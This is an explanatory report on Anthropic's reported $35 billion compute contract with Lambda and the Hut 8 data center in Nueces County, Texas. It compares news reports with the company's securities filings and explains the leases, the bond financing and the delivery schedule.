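# Anthropic's $35 billion cloud computing deal with Lambda

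## The four companies and how AI computing is rented

On 31 August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had agreed to buy $35 billion of cloud computing over six years from Lambda, a much smaller company that rents out AI chips. The chips are to run in a data center that Hut 8 is building in Nueces County, Texas. Nvidia, which makes the chips, reportedly holds the lease on the building. As of 10 November, Anthropic could cancel the contract because Lambda had missed a deadline, but it said it did not currently intend to, according to *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

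The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal* describes how the four companies are connected. Hut 8 builds the data center and leases the space to Nvidia. Lambda buys chips from Nvidia, installs them there and sells the resulting compute to Anthropic. Compute is processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips, that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Lambda therefore depends on Nvidia for both the chips and the space to house them.

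### The companies

Anthropic, the customer, is a San Francisco company that needs compute to train new versions of Claude and to answer users' requests. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and the amended versions Anthropic filed in November contain most of what it has disclosed about the Lambda contract. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and opened 34% above the offer price, as Euronews reported in *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion,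 according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and future compute commitments of $895.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter analysis of the filing, calculated that compute and infrastructure expenses were 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

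Lambda, the seller, is a neocloud in San Jose, California. Neoclouds are younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing of every kind. The twin brothers Stephen and Michael Balaban founded Lambda in 2012 to do AI research, and tried face recognition among other things. Around 2015, their app DreamScope, which made photographs look like oil paintings, attracted about a million users. Its popularity strained the company because processing the images took a great deal of compute (金融界, *出租算力的Lambda积压订单增至500亿美元，投前估值145亿美元*, 2026).

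More than 10,000 customers rent chips from Lambda's public cloud, which is open to anyone, and together they bring in roughly a third of its revenue. These are the company's own figures, given by its chief financial officer, Charles Fisher, at a panel that The Information wrote up as sponsored content. Most of the other revenue presumably comes from large contracts. Microsoft signed one in November 2025 for tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, but the companies did not disclose its exact size, according to Szkutak (2025), *Lambda inks multi-billion-dollar AI infrastructure deal with Microsoft*.

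Lambda raised $480 million in February 2025 in a round that included Nvidia. In November 2025 the investment firm TWG Global led a round of more than $1.5 billion, and Lambda's other backers include Nvidia's venture arm, Cathie Wood's ARK Invest and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to 金融界's *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元 为算力版图与IPO装填“弹药* (2026). In late August 2026, days before news of the Anthropic contract, Lambda was in talks to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more, as Dina reported in *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO* (2026). By October the round was still open, and Lambda had raised its target to as much as $4 billion at a valuation of $14.5 billion before the new money. The round was led by the investment firms Blackstone and Coatue, and Lambda planned to list on the stock market in 2027.

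In August Lambda also sought a $917 million loan to fund a contract with Nvidia, and lenders' orders reached $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor*). Nvidia is Lambda's largest customer as well as its supplier and shareholder. Later that month Lambda raised about $1 billion of private debt for chips that Microsoft will lease (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*).

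Lambda needs to raise so much money because it must pay for chips at the start, while customers pay rent over several years. The Anthropic contract makes that problem much larger. It averages about $5.8 billion a year over six years, while Lambda expects total revenue of somewhat more than $1.5 billion in 2026. Lambda's backlog, the orders customers have signed but it has not yet delivered, rose from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September, and the Anthropic contract is large enough to account for the whole increase. The contract is about 4% of Anthropic's compute commitments. If it fell through, Anthropic would have to find some replacement capacity, but Lambda would lose about 70% of its backlog in the year before its planned listing.

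Nvidia makes the graphics processing units, or GPUs, on which much of the industry trains and runs AI models, and neoclouds like Lambda buy them in bulk. Nvidia also backs these buyers financially, for instance by guaranteeing their obligations or promising to use capacity that they cannot sell. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank for firms that widen the market for its chips. In Texas, Nvidia reportedly leases the site from Hut 8. Hut 8 has described its tenant only as an investment-grade technology company, meaning one whose credit rating indicates that it is unlikely to default, but the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal identified the tenant as Nvidia.

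Hut 8, the landlord, used to be mainly a bitcoin miner. When it announced the first lease at its Texas campus, Beacon Point, in May 2026, Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) still called it a cryptocurrency miner that was shifting to AI data centers. Hut 8 now reports leases worth a total of $26.6 billion at Beacon Point and a second campus, River Bend in Louisiana. That total covers the leases' base terms, the first committed periods before any renewal. Anthropic is also involved at River Bend, under separate contracts through the cloud company Fluidstack.

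### The layers of a rented data center

An AI developer that rents compute pays one bill, but several businesses are usually involved in supplying it. A large cloud company such as Google may own nearly everything, from the building to the chips, while a neocloud typically owns the chips and rents the space that houses them.

| Layer | Usual owner | In the Texas deal |
|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Data center developer | Hut 8 |
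| Building, with power and cooling equipment | Data center developer or large cloud company | Hut 8, with Nvidia reportedly as tenant |
| Chips and servers | Cloud company | Lambda, which buys the chips from Nvidia |
| Cloud service | Cloud company | Lambda |
| AI models | AI developer | Anthropic |

Chips are the largest cost of a data center. Newsio's *Google and Anthropic announce cloud deal worth tens of billions of dollars* (2025) cites industry estimates that a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data center costs about $50 billion, including about $35 billion for chips.

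Lenders generally assume that a GPU loses its value over six years, whereas the Beacon Point leases run for 15. Lambda's contract with Anthropic also lasts six years, so the chips could be near the end of their assumed life when it expires, with about nine years left on the building leases. Executives at the neoclouds dispute the assumption. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave, a competitor of Lambda, said on the same panel as Fisher that Nvidia models several generations old still earn strong returns. He has an interest in saying so, since CoreWeave borrows against such chips. But if he is right, the equipment still has value after the first customer leaves, which matters to anyone who lends to a neocloud.

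The industry measures computing capacity in megawatts rather than chips because electricity is the limit that stays fixed. A hall that can supply 10 megawatts to its computers can run 100 racks that draw 100 kilowatts each, or 50 racks of a later generation that draw 200 kilowatts each. The number and speed of the chips will change over the life of the building, but its wiring, cooling and agreement with the electricity company will still allow about 10 megawatts. A landlord can therefore lease a building by the megawatt before anyone knows which chips will go into it.

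News reports often mix two measures of a data center's power. IT capacity is the power available to the computers themselves. Utility capacity is the total the grid connection can supply, which is larger because it also covers cooling and losses in transformers and cables. Beacon Point has one gigawatt of utility capacity, and Hut 8 has leased out all 704 megawatts of the campus's IT capacity. The remaining 296 megawatts or so are for cooling, losses and whatever reserve the design includes. BIC Magazine's *Anthropic signs $35B AI cloud deal tied to Texas data center* carried a Reuters account in which an anonymous source put the Anthropic contract at about 350 megawatts. That figure fits IT capacity, since the campus has two phases with 352 megawatts of IT capacity each.

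### Why AI developers rent, and why bitcoin miners became landlords

Despite its large computing bills, Anthropic mostly rents data centers instead of building its own, partly for speed. A data center can take years to finance and build, while demand for an AI product can double in months. Fisher called this a "choreography problem" more than a shortage of capital. By renting, an AI developer can use a site that someone else began preparing years earlier.

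Developers also rent because of the upfront cost. At $50 billion a gigawatt, a developer that built all its own capacity would have to raise the full cost before earning anything from it. Renting spreads that cost over the life of the contract, and the cloud company does the borrowing. The cloud company is also left with the chips, which may be out of date by the time the contract ends. In return, the developer pays a higher price, because the cloud company has to cover its interest and make a profit. The premium is highest for capacity at short notice. Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and said it cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

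Some arrangements fall between renting a finished service and owning everything. In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion program with Fluidstack to build data centers customized for its own workloads, starting in Texas and New York. By June 2026 it had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centers and manage them itself, with a combined capacity of over one gigawatt, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026). In these arrangements Anthropic takes on more of the layers, along with more of the work and risk. Under the simpler Lambda contract, Anthropic buys a service and Lambda has to assemble the layers beneath it.

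Bitcoin miners entered this market with access to power that AI companies lacked. Miners run warehouses of machines that compete to add entries to the currency's ledger and earn new coins for doing so. Electricity is their main running cost, so they spent years finding cheap power and securing large grid connections. A newcomer that applies for a connection of several hundred megawatts may wait years for the electricity company to study the request and build the lines. A miner that already has one can offer a site much sooner. Leasing the site long term to a financially strong tenant also gives the miner steadier income than mining a coin whose price swings.

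CoreWeave also began in cryptocurrency, as Atlantic Crypto in 2017, but it mined Ethereum rather than bitcoin and used Nvidia GPUs, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal*. When mining margins shrank in 2019, it could rent those same chips to other users, so it became a cloud company. Bitcoin machines perform only one kind of calculation and are useless for AI, but a bitcoin miner can still use its power, land and experience of running large electrical sites, which suit it to being a landlord.

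### Three terms in the contracts

A take-or-pay commitment is a promise to pay for capacity once the supplier delivers it, whether or not the buyer uses it. Credit support is when a stronger company gives a guarantee, signs a lease or makes a similar promise so that a weaker one can borrow or rent on better terms. A sublease is a lease that a tenant grants to another occupant.

A hypothetical example shows how they fit together. A small cloud company wants to rent a 10-megawatt hall for 15 years. A customer has already promised to pay it $100 million a year for computing. Under this take-or-pay agreement, the customer owes nothing while the hall is unfinished, but once the machines are running it owes the full amount even if it leaves half of them idle. The landlord still doubts that such a young company will be paying rent in 15 years. A chipmaker hoping to sell it the machines could guarantee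 the rent, which would be credit support. Or the chipmaker could sign the lease itself and sublet the hall to the cloud company. The landlord would then have a tenant it trusts, and the chipmaker would still owe the rent if the cloud company failed.

Anthropic's deals involve all three. Its amended S-1 lists at least $276.2 billion of commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the three companies deliver it, as Sean explained in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). At River Bend, Google provides credit support for Fluidstack's lease. In Texas, Lambda needs a sublease because the building's tenant is reportedly Nvidia. Neither company has disclosed what Lambda would pay for the space. If Lambda does not secure its lease, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends, under the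 terms in Anthropic's 2 November filing, which Cape Fear Advisors examined.

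## What was reported about the deal and what filings confirmed

By 2 November, Anthropic itself had stated the contract's value. For most of the previous two months, the public had known about the contract only from news reports citing unnamed sources.

News coverage of computing deals often merges four stages that can be months or years apart. A journalist reports a deal, citing an unnamed source. Another outlet confirms it through its own source. One of the companies discloses the contract in a securities filing, where it is legally liable for false statements. Then the supplier delivers working machines to the customer. The Lambda deal was reported and confirmed by a second outlet on the same day, 31 August, and had been disclosed in a filing by 2 November. Delivery was still a long way off when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, because the data center was unfinished.

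Some early coverage treated these stages as one. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Committed $35 Billion to Compute*, wrote on 2 September that Anthropic had signed the obligation "against money it has not yet raised", but neither company had yet confirmed that a contract existed. The claim about unraised money was also doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, more than three times the price of the Lambda contract. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, far more than it had on hand, so the wider worry about how it will pay for them has some basis. But those payments are spread over many years, and in early September Anthropic had not yet incurred the cost of the Lambda contract.

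### The reports of 31 August and 1 September

The Wall Street Journal reported the deal on Monday 31 August. A source confirmed it to Reuters the same day, and CNA carried the Reuters story as *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). Bloomberg also reported the deal that day, and ServerNews summarised its story in Russian in *Anthropic заключила облачную сделку с поддерживаемой NVIDIA компанией Lambda на $35 млрд* (2026). The news agency AFP followed on 1 September, citing its own source, and eNCA carried the AFP story as *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026).

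All four named Lambda as the seller and gave the price as $35 billion. The other details have narrower support.

| Detail | Outlets that had it from their own sources | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | The Journal, Reuters, Bloomberg, AFP | Anthropic's filings give $34.9 billion |
| Six years | AFP | The Energy Mag gave the same term |
| About 350 megawatts | Reuters | Fits one phase of Hut 8's campus |
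| Nueces County, Texas | The Journal, Reuters | Bloomberg's source also described a Hut 8 site in Texas |
| Nvidia holds the lease | The Journal | The Financial Times named Nvidia as Hut 8's tenant |

AFP's source is the clearest authority for the deal's six-year term. The Energy Mag attributed the same term to people familiar with the transaction. It relied on the Journal for other parts of its account, so the Journal may well have reported the term first. The capacity figure came from the person who spoke to Reuters and who, according to Verdict, asked for anonymity because the details were not public.

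Nearly every article mentioned Nvidia's lease, but almost all of them relied on the Journal's reporting. Outlook Business, retelling the Reuters story, attributed the lease to the Journal and the confirmation of the agreement to Reuters' own source. AFP also attributed the lease to the Journal. 金融界's *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026), which closely resembles the Bloomberg story, attributed it only to earlier media reports. The Financial Times was the exception, since it had already named Nvidia as the tenant of Hut 8's campus in a report about the building rather than Anthropic.

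Even the price, which four outlets reported, may have come from fewer than four sources. Reuters, Bloomberg and AFP each cited one unnamed person, who may have been the same person each time. Their reports make it unlikely that the Journal misunderstood what it was told, since someone with knowledge of the deal repeated the main facts to other reporters. They are weaker evidence that this person had a complete picture or had no reason to make the deal look good. Both companies had reason to impress investors, since Lambda was trying to raise up to $3 billion that week and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

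Turner's *Anthropic Strikes $35bn Lambda Compute Deal* reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that Nvidia, Lambda and Hut 8 did not immediately respond to requests for comment. On 2 September, w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026) noted that none of the four companies had commented publicly. Anthropic has announced some of its computing deals, such as the $50 billion Fluidstack program in 2025.

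### Where the accounts disagree

The sources disagree most sharply about who holds the lease. The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) identifies Lambda as the leaseholder and describes Nvidia as having a separate arrangement with Hut 8 to secure the capacity. This matters because whoever holds the main lease owes Hut 8 rent for 15 years.

The Next Web cited only the Journal and Reuters and said it had not independently verified the report. It therefore had no source of its own contradicting the Journal's account that Lambda would pay Nvidia for the space.

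In May, Bloomberg quoted Hut 8 describing its tenant as a "high-investment-grade company". That description also fits Nvidia better than Lambda, a startup that still depends on private funding rounds and loans secured by its contracts.

Anthropic's later filings also suggest that Lambda did not obtain a lease in the summer, because on 2 November Anthropic's commitment still depended on Lambda securing one. On 19 November the analyst Nick Patience wrote that Lambda had missed a lease deadline. 金融界 described it as a deadline for completing the data center, but Hut 8 is building the data center. The Next Web probably confused the main lease with the sublease that Lambda would need from Nvidia.

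The Next Web also wrote that the term of the deal was undisclosed. The companies had not stated a term, but by 1 September AFP had reported that it was six years, citing an unnamed source.

Accounts of the capacity differ by a factor of two. *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보* (정, 2026), a Korean report that credits the Journal, gives 700 megawatts. Reuters' source said about 350 megawatts. The larger figure is almost exactly the IT capacity of the whole Beacon Point campus. Either the Korean report applied the campus total to Anthropic's contract, or the Journal and Reuters reported different figures.

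The price suggests that 350 megawatts is the right figure. At that capacity, Anthropic would pay about $100 million per megawatt over the life of the contract. Its contract with Nscale, a London cloud company, is the same length, also involves Nvidia chips, and costs about $98 million per megawatt ($45 billion for 460 megawatts). At 700 megawatts, Lambda would be charging about half as much per megawatt as Nscale. A discount that large is possible but would be surprising from a company that has to borrow heavily to buy the chips.

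The Korean report also called the agreement a sublease, in which Anthropic would rent a data center that Lambda operates. Reuters and Bloomberg called it a cloud-computing deal, and 金融界's November article called it a server rental. Under a sublease, Anthropic would rent space and might have to supply and run the machines itself. The other descriptions better fit the reported arrangement, in which Lambda installs the chips and Anthropic pays to use them.

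### What Anthropic's filings added

Anthropic did not file its prospectus publicly until 26 October, though publication had seemed close when the Lambda story appeared. Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda* mentioned reports that the prospectus would become public after Labor Day, which fell on 7 September.

Reuters saw Anthropic's confidential draft filing in September. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reports that, in the draft, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on infrastructure with six partners. The total shows the scale of Anthropic's plans but cannot confirm the price of any one contract.

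The amendment of 2 November gives a price, which Cape Fear Advisors reported as $34.9 billion. That is within $100 million of the figure in the August stories, so the difference is just rounding. Unnamed sources were about as accurate on the Nscale contract, which they put at $45 billion. Patience, citing the amended filing, gives $44.6 billion as the amount that depends on financing. In both cases the sources evidently knew the contract price.

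The size of the deal is slightly uncertain because Cape Fear Advisors describes $34.9 billion "of the Lambda commitment" as ending if there is no lease. This could mean that Anthropic has also promised Lambda a smaller amount that does not depend on the Texas site. 金融界 and Patience both treat $34.9 billion as the size of the whole contract. The August reports gave almost the same number for the Texas deal alone, so any additional commitment would have to be a separate purchase.

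The filings have done less to confirm the six-year term. 金融界 and Patience give the amount and Anthropic's right to cancel, but not the deal's length, so the source for the term is still unnamed people who spoke to reporters in August and September. The lease condition supports the claim that Lambda needed space from someone else, but it doesn't identify the landlord. The Journal and the Financial Times remain the sources for Nvidia's role.

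In another amendment to the prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it could now cancel the Lambda contract and reported total purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing and running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total had been $895.4 billion eight days earlier. In between, Anthropic agreed to buy about $10 billion more from Microsoft and Google, 金融界 reported. Removing the $34.9 billion for Lambda should therefore have lowered the total by about $25 billion. Instead it rose by $5.5 billion, which suggests that Anthropic was still counting the Lambda contract in full.

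Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is stronger evidence than the press reports, but it is still one party's account. Its cover carries the usual warnings that the prospectus is incomplete and may change, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on its accuracy. The growth in Lambda's backlog is consistent with Anthropic's account.

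### The $45 billion version

Reports that Anthropic signed a six-year compute deal worth about $45 billion before its IPO probably refer to Nscale, not Lambda. Stanciuc (2026) reported the Nscale contract in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* on 26 August, five days before the Lambda story. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026) gives the amount, the six-year term and the pre-IPO timing.

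The sentence is partly right about the Lambda deal. The amount is $10 billion too high. The six-year term matches what AFP's source said, although the source did not say when it would begin. The deal did come before the IPO, by about 11 weeks. "Locked in" is wrong because the commitment depended on Lambda finding space for the chips, and Anthropic has since gained the right to cancel. The phrase would also be too strong for Nscale, which still had to find the financing for its contract in November.

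The two deals are easy to confuse because they have the same reported length, Nvidia has invested in both suppliers, and AFP described both deals in one short article. Nscale was also about to list its shares in New York, so "the IPO" could mean either company's.

The $45 billion could also be the sum of two deals. The Next Web listed two $10 billion figures, either of which would bring Lambda's $35 billion to that total. One was an arrangement between Anthropic and a week-old cloud startup, and the other was for compute that Anthropic was discussing with Meta. Anthropic also has another contract reported at $45 billion, with SpaceX, which Turner mentioned in the same sentence as its deal with Fluidstack.

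Of these, only the Nscale contract matches both the amount and the six-year term without adding figures together. If a writer attributes $45 billion to Lambda, the best guess is that they confused it with Nscale, but the matching numbers don't prove this.

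## The Texas data center and its 15-year lease

Lambda is to install its chips for Anthropic at Beacon Point, a campus that Hut 8 is building on about 521 acres in Nueces County, around Corpus Christi on the Texas coast. One tenant has leased all of the campus's computing space under two 15-year leases, which Hut 8 announced in May and July 2026, before the Lambda deal became public. The tenant therefore owes Hut 8 rent for finished space even if Lambda never moves in.

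### The campus

Hut 8 first planned to use Beacon Point for bitcoin mining by an affiliate, American Bitcoin. Chief executive Asher Genoot said on an August earnings call that the company had initially been unsure whether the location suited AI (Hut 8, 2026). As demand for AI computing grew, customers became less particular about location, and Hut 8 leased the power for AI instead. No bitcoin mine ever operated there. The site was undeveloped land, so Hut 8 has to build everything, including the substation that will take power from the grid.

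The electricity delivery company AEP Texas has agreed to connect the full gigawatt of utility capacity, with 500 megawatts for each of the campus's two 352-megawatt phases.

Hut 8 (2026) reported on 20 July that it had redesigned the first data hall to follow Nvidia's DSX reference architecture, a blueprint for very large AI data centers. The redesign gave the company 57% more IT capacity to lease out on the same land and with the same grid connection. If that figure applies to the whole first phase, the earlier design would have had about 224 megawatts of IT capacity.

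The engineering company Jacobs has a multibillion-dollar contract to build the first phase, according to King & Spalding, the law firm that represented Hut 8 in the negotiations. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, is working with Jacobs.

In July, Hut 8 said that site preparation was underway and that it had bought the critical equipment with long delivery times. By 4 August it was building the first phase and the substation, according to Hut 8's *Power-first execution model compounds* (2026). In its third-quarter results on 4 November, Hut 8 (2026) described its contracted projects as advancing toward delivery, a description too general to show how much of the campus has been built.

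### What the leases are worth

Hut 8 (2026) announced the first lease, worth $9.8 billion over 15 years, on 6 May. The second, announced on 20 July, has the same length and value and substantially the same terms. Together, the two leases are worth $19.6 billion over their base terms.

That sum is rent for the buildings and does not cover the chips. The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease* explains that under a triple-net lease the tenant pays taxes, insurance and operating expenses on top of the rent. Hut 8 expects each lease to produce $9.8 billion of net operating income, which is the rent minus any property expenses the tenant does not reimburse. Since this equals the full rent, Hut 8 expects to bear almost none of the buildings' running costs. It still has to pay its own overheads and the interest on its construction debt.

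The rent rises by 3% a year. Hut 8 puts the average rent at $655 million a year for each lease, which implies about $530 million in the first full year and about $800 million in the fifteenth. Annual rent for the whole campus would therefore start at a little over $1 billion and reach about $1.6 billion.

Each lease gives the tenant three five-year renewal options. If the tenant used all of them, both leases would run for 30 years and be worth a combined $50.2 billion. Hut 8 appears to assume that the rent would keep rising 3% a year, since that rate produces almost exactly this total over 30 years. The tenant has not committed to paying about $30.6 billion of it, or 61%. It would first decide whether to renew in the early 2040s, and could leave then if space had become cheaper elsewhere.

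The base terms are much firmer. Hut 8 describes the second lease as take-or-pay. Particle.news' *Hut 8 Inks $9.8 Billion 15-Year AI Data Center Lease in Texas* reports that the first lease is also take-or-pay and has no termination for convenience, so the tenant cannot leave simply because it no longer wants the space. This is second-hand, since Particle.news summarises other outlets' reporting, but it is plausible because investors would be unlikely to lend billions of dollars against a lease that the tenant could drop at will. Such leases usually still let a tenant out if the landlord fails to deliver the building.

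On 1 December, Hut 8 announced a separate $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed AI developer at an undisclosed location, and put the value of all its AI leases at $35.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* pointed out that the new lease and the earlier ones, worth about $26.6 billion, total only $33.8 billion. Hut 8 may have revised the value of an older lease, possibly one at Beacon Point, or changed how it calculates the total.

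### How the tenant was identified

Hut 8 declined to name the tenant when it announced the first lease, Bloomberg reported. The company said in its announcement, reproduced in IREI's *Hut 8 commercializes first phase of 1 GW Beacon Point*, that the tenant would install dedicated computing equipment for AI training and inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests).

Hut 8 (2026) told bond investors on 9 June that the tenant had a credit rating of AA− or higher, which narrowed the list of possible companies. Only a few companies, including Nvidia, have a rating in these four highest grades.

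On 28 July, the Financial Times named Nvidia as the tenant, citing five people familiar with the deal, and put the value of the leases at up to $50 billion. Reuters relayed the story in *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Hut 8 had published the maximum value of $50.2 billion eight days earlier without naming the tenant.

Neither company has confirmed the leaseholder's identity, but the identification is fairly well supported. The Financial Times had five sources, and the Wall Street Journal later reported the same leaseholder. The use of Nvidia's blueprint adds a little support, although another tenant could have chosen the same design.

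Hut 8's description of the tenant's role is harder to reconcile with the Lambda deal. Hut 8 said in May that the tenant would install the computing equipment, but under the arrangement reported in August, Lambda would buy and install the chips. Nvidia's plans for the site may have changed over the summer, or Hut 8 may have used loose wording to cover any equipment the tenant allowed into the building.

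### How a strong tenant makes borrowing cheaper

Hut 8 had revenue of $74.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $177.1 million, mainly because its bitcoin and other digital assets fell in value. On 9 June it completed a $4.25 billion bond sale to build the first phase, at an interest rate of 6.129%. The interest is about $260 million a year, while Hut 8's revenue at its second-quarter pace would be about $300 million. Investors bought the bonds because the tenant's rent, rather than Hut 8's existing business, will repay them.

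A 15-year lease to a company with a very high credit rating gives the landlord a predictable income to borrow against. Hut 8 then borrowed through a subsidiary, Beacon Point DC LLC. The bond is non-recourse, so if the project fails, investors can claim the subsidiary's assets but cannot pursue the parent company. Investors therefore needed to know whether Hut 8 would finish the building and whether the tenant would pay, and had little reason to study Hut 8's bitcoin holdings.

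The rent, about $530 million in the first full year, is twice the annual interest on the subsidiary's $4.25 billion debt. The subsidiary also has to repay the principal gradually by 2042. Equal annual payments of interest and principal over 15 years would be about $440 million each, leaving a margin of roughly $90 million in the first year and more each year after that. The actual schedule is different. Genoot said Hut 8 had "pushed amortization" from two years at its Louisiana campus to four at Beacon Point, which seems to mean that repayment of the principal starts later.

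Full repayment by 2042 also means Hut 8 will not have to refinance a large part of the debt when the lease ends. That prospect would worry lenders, because nobody knows what a 15-year-old AI data center will be worth or whether the tenant will renew.

The rating agency Moody's graded the bond Baa2, which is investment grade but five steps below the equivalent of AA−, the lowest rating the tenant could have had. Most of the gap probably reflects construction risk, because the tenant's lease is worth little to bondholders until the data center is built.

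Hut 8 paid 1.65 percentage points more than the US government would have paid on comparable debt. In the same quarter, it refinanced a $200 million loan secured by bitcoin, and the rate fell from 9% to 7%. The $4.25 billion Beacon Point bond is 21 times as large and pays for a building that does not exist yet, but its rate is lower, at 6.129%. At 7%, the bond would cost Hut 8 about $37 million more a year, which is a rough estimate of what the lease saves it. The true saving is probably larger, since it is doubtful that anyone would have lent Hut 8 that much at 7% without the lease, or with a startup like Lambda as the tenant.

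The bond pays for the first phase and the substation, along with fees and a reserve for debt payments. As of 4 August, Hut 8 was still considering how to finance the second phase.

### What will happen in 2027

Hut 8 plans to energise the grid connection at Beacon Point in the first quarter of 2027. Before Anthropic can use any computing there, Hut 8 must also hand over a finished hall, and Lambda must install its chips, test the system and open it to Anthropic.

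| Step | Timing | Latest dated source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection energised | First quarter of 2027 | Hut 8, 4 August 2026 |
| First hall of phase 1 handed over | Third quarter of 2027 | Hut 8, 4 August 2026 |
| First hall of phase 2 handed over | Second quarter of 2028 | Hut 8, 20 July 2026 |
| Chips installed | No public date | Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026, when its commitment still depended on Lambda securing a lease |
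| Anthropic receives service | No public date | Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026, when it could cancel the contract |

Once the connection is energised, electricity reaches the campus substation, and Hut 8 can supply the buildings and test their electrical and cooling equipment under load. Hut 8 allows about half a year between this step and the first handover.

The third-quarter date applies to one of the six halls in the first phase. If the halls are equal in size, each has about 59 megawatts of IT capacity, roughly a sixth of what Anthropic's contract reportedly covers. After that date, Lambda would need time to install the racks, connect them and test them together. Anthropic would probably receive its first computing capacity from the site in late 2027 at the earliest, and the rest as Hut 8 finished the other halls.

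Stock analysts also expected a gradual opening. *Hut 8 revenue set for sharp AI infrastructure inflection* (Verma and Mohanty, 2026) collected their revenue forecasts for the Hut 8 division that includes both AI campuses. The forecasts averaged $5 million for 2026, $239 million for 2027 and $1.2 billion for 2028. Hut 8 expects the two campuses to bring in more than $1.75 billion in an average year once they are full, so the analysts evidently thought that most of the halls would start bringing in rent in 2028 or later.

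Anthropic might have to wait even longer if Lambda uses the second phase, where Lambda could not install anything before the second quarter of 2028. The reported 350 megawatts would fill either phase. Hut 8 had not yet raised the money for the second phase's buildings when it last described its financing plans in August.

### What could delay the site

Hut 8 has never finished a project like Beacon Point. On the August call, its head of investor relations, Mark Eidelman, told Genoot that investors' most common concern was that the company had not yet delivered anything of this size, on this timeline, for tenants of this quality. Genoot replied that the schedule rested on conservative assumptions and that Hut 8 had repeatedly energised industrial-scale sites. That record is good evidence that the company can manage a large grid connection, but weaker evidence that it can build the data halls,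 because AI servers need much more elaborate cooling and networking than bitcoin machines do.

Genoot also cited the leases and bonds as proof of Hut 8's ability. Tenants and investors examined the company closely before committing billions of dollars, but they were judging its plans. The Louisiana campus will be a better test. Hut 8 began putting up structural steel there in June and is due to deliver the first hall in the second quarter of 2027, one quarter before the first hall at Beacon Point.

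A delay would be expensive for Hut 8. Interest on the Beacon Point bond costs about $22 million a month, and the tenant presumably pays no rent on a hall before receiving it. The reserve would cover some of the interest but would not help Lambda, which needs finished halls to earn anything from Anthropic.

Water is the main local issue in coverage of the site. On 8 June, Hofmann (2026) reported in *Beacon Point AI*, for the Corpus Christi television station KRIS 6, that the area was in a Stage 3 drought and that Hut 8 had promised to avoid using municipal water by using closed-loop cooling. Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water and must constantly replace it. A closed loop recirculates the same liquid between the hot equipment and a cooler, so it needs water mainly for the first filling and occasional top-ups.

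The cooling technology makes very low water use believable, but the scope of the promise is unclear. KRIS 6 described it both as zero municipal water use and as no local water use for cooling. A promise of zero municipal use would still allow Hut 8 to draw on a private well or truck water in, while one limited to cooling would allow water for construction, staff and fire protection. Closed-loop systems that release heat without evaporation also tend to use more electricity, especially in hot weather, and generating it can consume water elsewhere. For residents under drought restrictions, a binding limit on the site's total water use would be more useful than a description of its cooling system.

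Hut 8 has some local support. It is developing the campus with AEP Texas and the Corpus Christi Regional Economic Development Corporation, according to RTTNews' *Hut 8 Commercializes First Phase Of Beacon Point AI Data Center Campus*.

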